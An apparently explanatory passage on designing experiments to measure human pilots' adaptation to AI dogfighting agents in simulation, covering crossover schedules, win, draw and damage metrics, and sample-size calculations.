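| Stage | Fights per pilot | Group 1 faces | Group 2 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in the simulator | 20 | C | C |
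| First block | 11 | A | B |
| Time to learn | 22 | A | B |
| Late block | 11 | A | B |
| After the switch | 11 | B | A |
| Return | 11 | A | B |

Most of the familiarisation happens in the practice stage, which should continue beyond 20 fights if a pilot is still improving. Each block of 11 fights uses the same 11 starting positions in a new random order, so that a high or low start can't favour one block over another. The pilots know that their opponent may change but not when, because a pilot who knows the agent is new might drop a tactic before finding out whether it still works. Ideally, the person running the session doesn't know when either.

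The block after the switch has to be short because the pilots will immediately begin to learn the new agent's habits. They then fly against the original agent again to check for fatigue. If a group's results fall at the switch and recover as soon as the original agent returns, fatigue is an unlikely cause of the drop.

Suppose the pilots' win rates come out as follows.

| | First block | Late block | After the switch |
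|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5% against A | 40% against A | 12% against B |
| Group 2 | 8% against B | 36% against B | 10% against A |

Group 1, which had practised against A, beat it 40% of the time, while group 2, which had practised the same amount against B, beat A only 10% of the time. The 30-percentage-point difference is opponent-specific adaptation. The other 5 points of group 1's gain come from familiarisation and any unlearning of training rules, because group 2 gained them without having met A. The same comparison for B gives 24 points of opponent-specific adaptation and 4 points from the other causes. Each comparison uses results against only one agent, so it works even if A and B are not quite equal in strength. They should still be close, because if B beat every pilot, the results could not show a lasting gain.

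A pilot may improve against agent A but not agent B without having found a weakness in A. For example, A may take advantage of a mistake that B doesn't, so pilots who stop making it do better only against A. To check whether A has a weakness, developers could have a program fly the pilots' new tactic against A and see whether it wins more than half the time.

PHANG-MAN, which Pope and colleagues built, was a possible second agent at AlphaDogfight. But two 5–0 scores against pilots are far too few to show that it and Falco were equally hard for humans to beat. The organisers would have needed to test both against more pilots first.

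### What to measure

Wins are the clearest measure, but it matters how researchers count draws. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat (2023)*, one self-play agent won 726 of 1,000 fights, lost 99 and drew 175. The paper reports a win probability of 0.88, which leaves out the draws, while counting each draw as half a win gives 0.81. The first measure would not show any improvement by a pilot who learned only to force draws.

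Survival time is useful feedback for a pilot who keeps losing, but it can be misleading on its own. A pilot may last the full 300 seconds by flying away without threatening the agent, while one who gets much better may have shorter fights because the wins come sooner. In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI (2025)*, an agent's fights were short early in training because the enemy destroyed it, grew longer as it learned to cope, and then became shorter again as it learned to finish its task.

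Damage helps to separate these cases. The next table gives three invented fights, in which each aircraft starts with a health of 1.

| Fight | Length (s) | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies away | 300 | 0 | 0.1 | Draw |
| Pilot fights back | 60 | 0.7 | 1 | Loss |
| Pilot wins early | 25 | 1 | 0.3 | Win |

Ranking these fights by survival time puts them in the reverse order of how dangerous the pilot was to the opponent. Banger's longer fifth fight was only a defensive improvement, since Falco took no damage in it. Researchers should also count crashes separately, because an aircraft that goes below the hard deck loses without taking any damage from its opponent.

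### How many fights

For a rise in win rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the usual approximation for the number of fights in each block is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a rise in win rate from 5% to 40%, $n$ is 21.1, so each block needs 22 fights. The approximation is rough at such low win rates, because a pilot who wins 5% of the time will win only about one fight in 22. A standard correction raises the requirement to 27 fights per block.

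The formula also assumes that every fight is independent. Fights by the same pilot tend to resemble each other because pilots differ in skill and in how fast they learn. If each pilot flies $m$ fights in a block and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 11 fights per pilot and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2. Smaller changes need far more fights.

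| Change in win rate | Fights per block if independent | With 11 fights per pilot and a correlation of 0.1 | Pilots per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 40% | 22 | 44 | 4 |
| 40% to 20% | 82 | 164 | 15 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 | 870 | 80 |

Eight pilots would therefore be just enough to detect a large effect. A few more would be safer, because four per group would give only a rough estimate of how much pilots vary. Each pilot would fly 86 fights under the schedule above, which would take about six days at 15 a day.

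Adding fights can't make up for having too few pilots. With a correlation of 0.1 between fights by the same pilot, any number of fights by one pilot gives no more information about pilots in general than one fight each by ten pilots. If the aim is only to show that one particular pilot improved, 22 to 27 fights per block could be enough, as long as tiredness or a good day doesn't affect a whole block.
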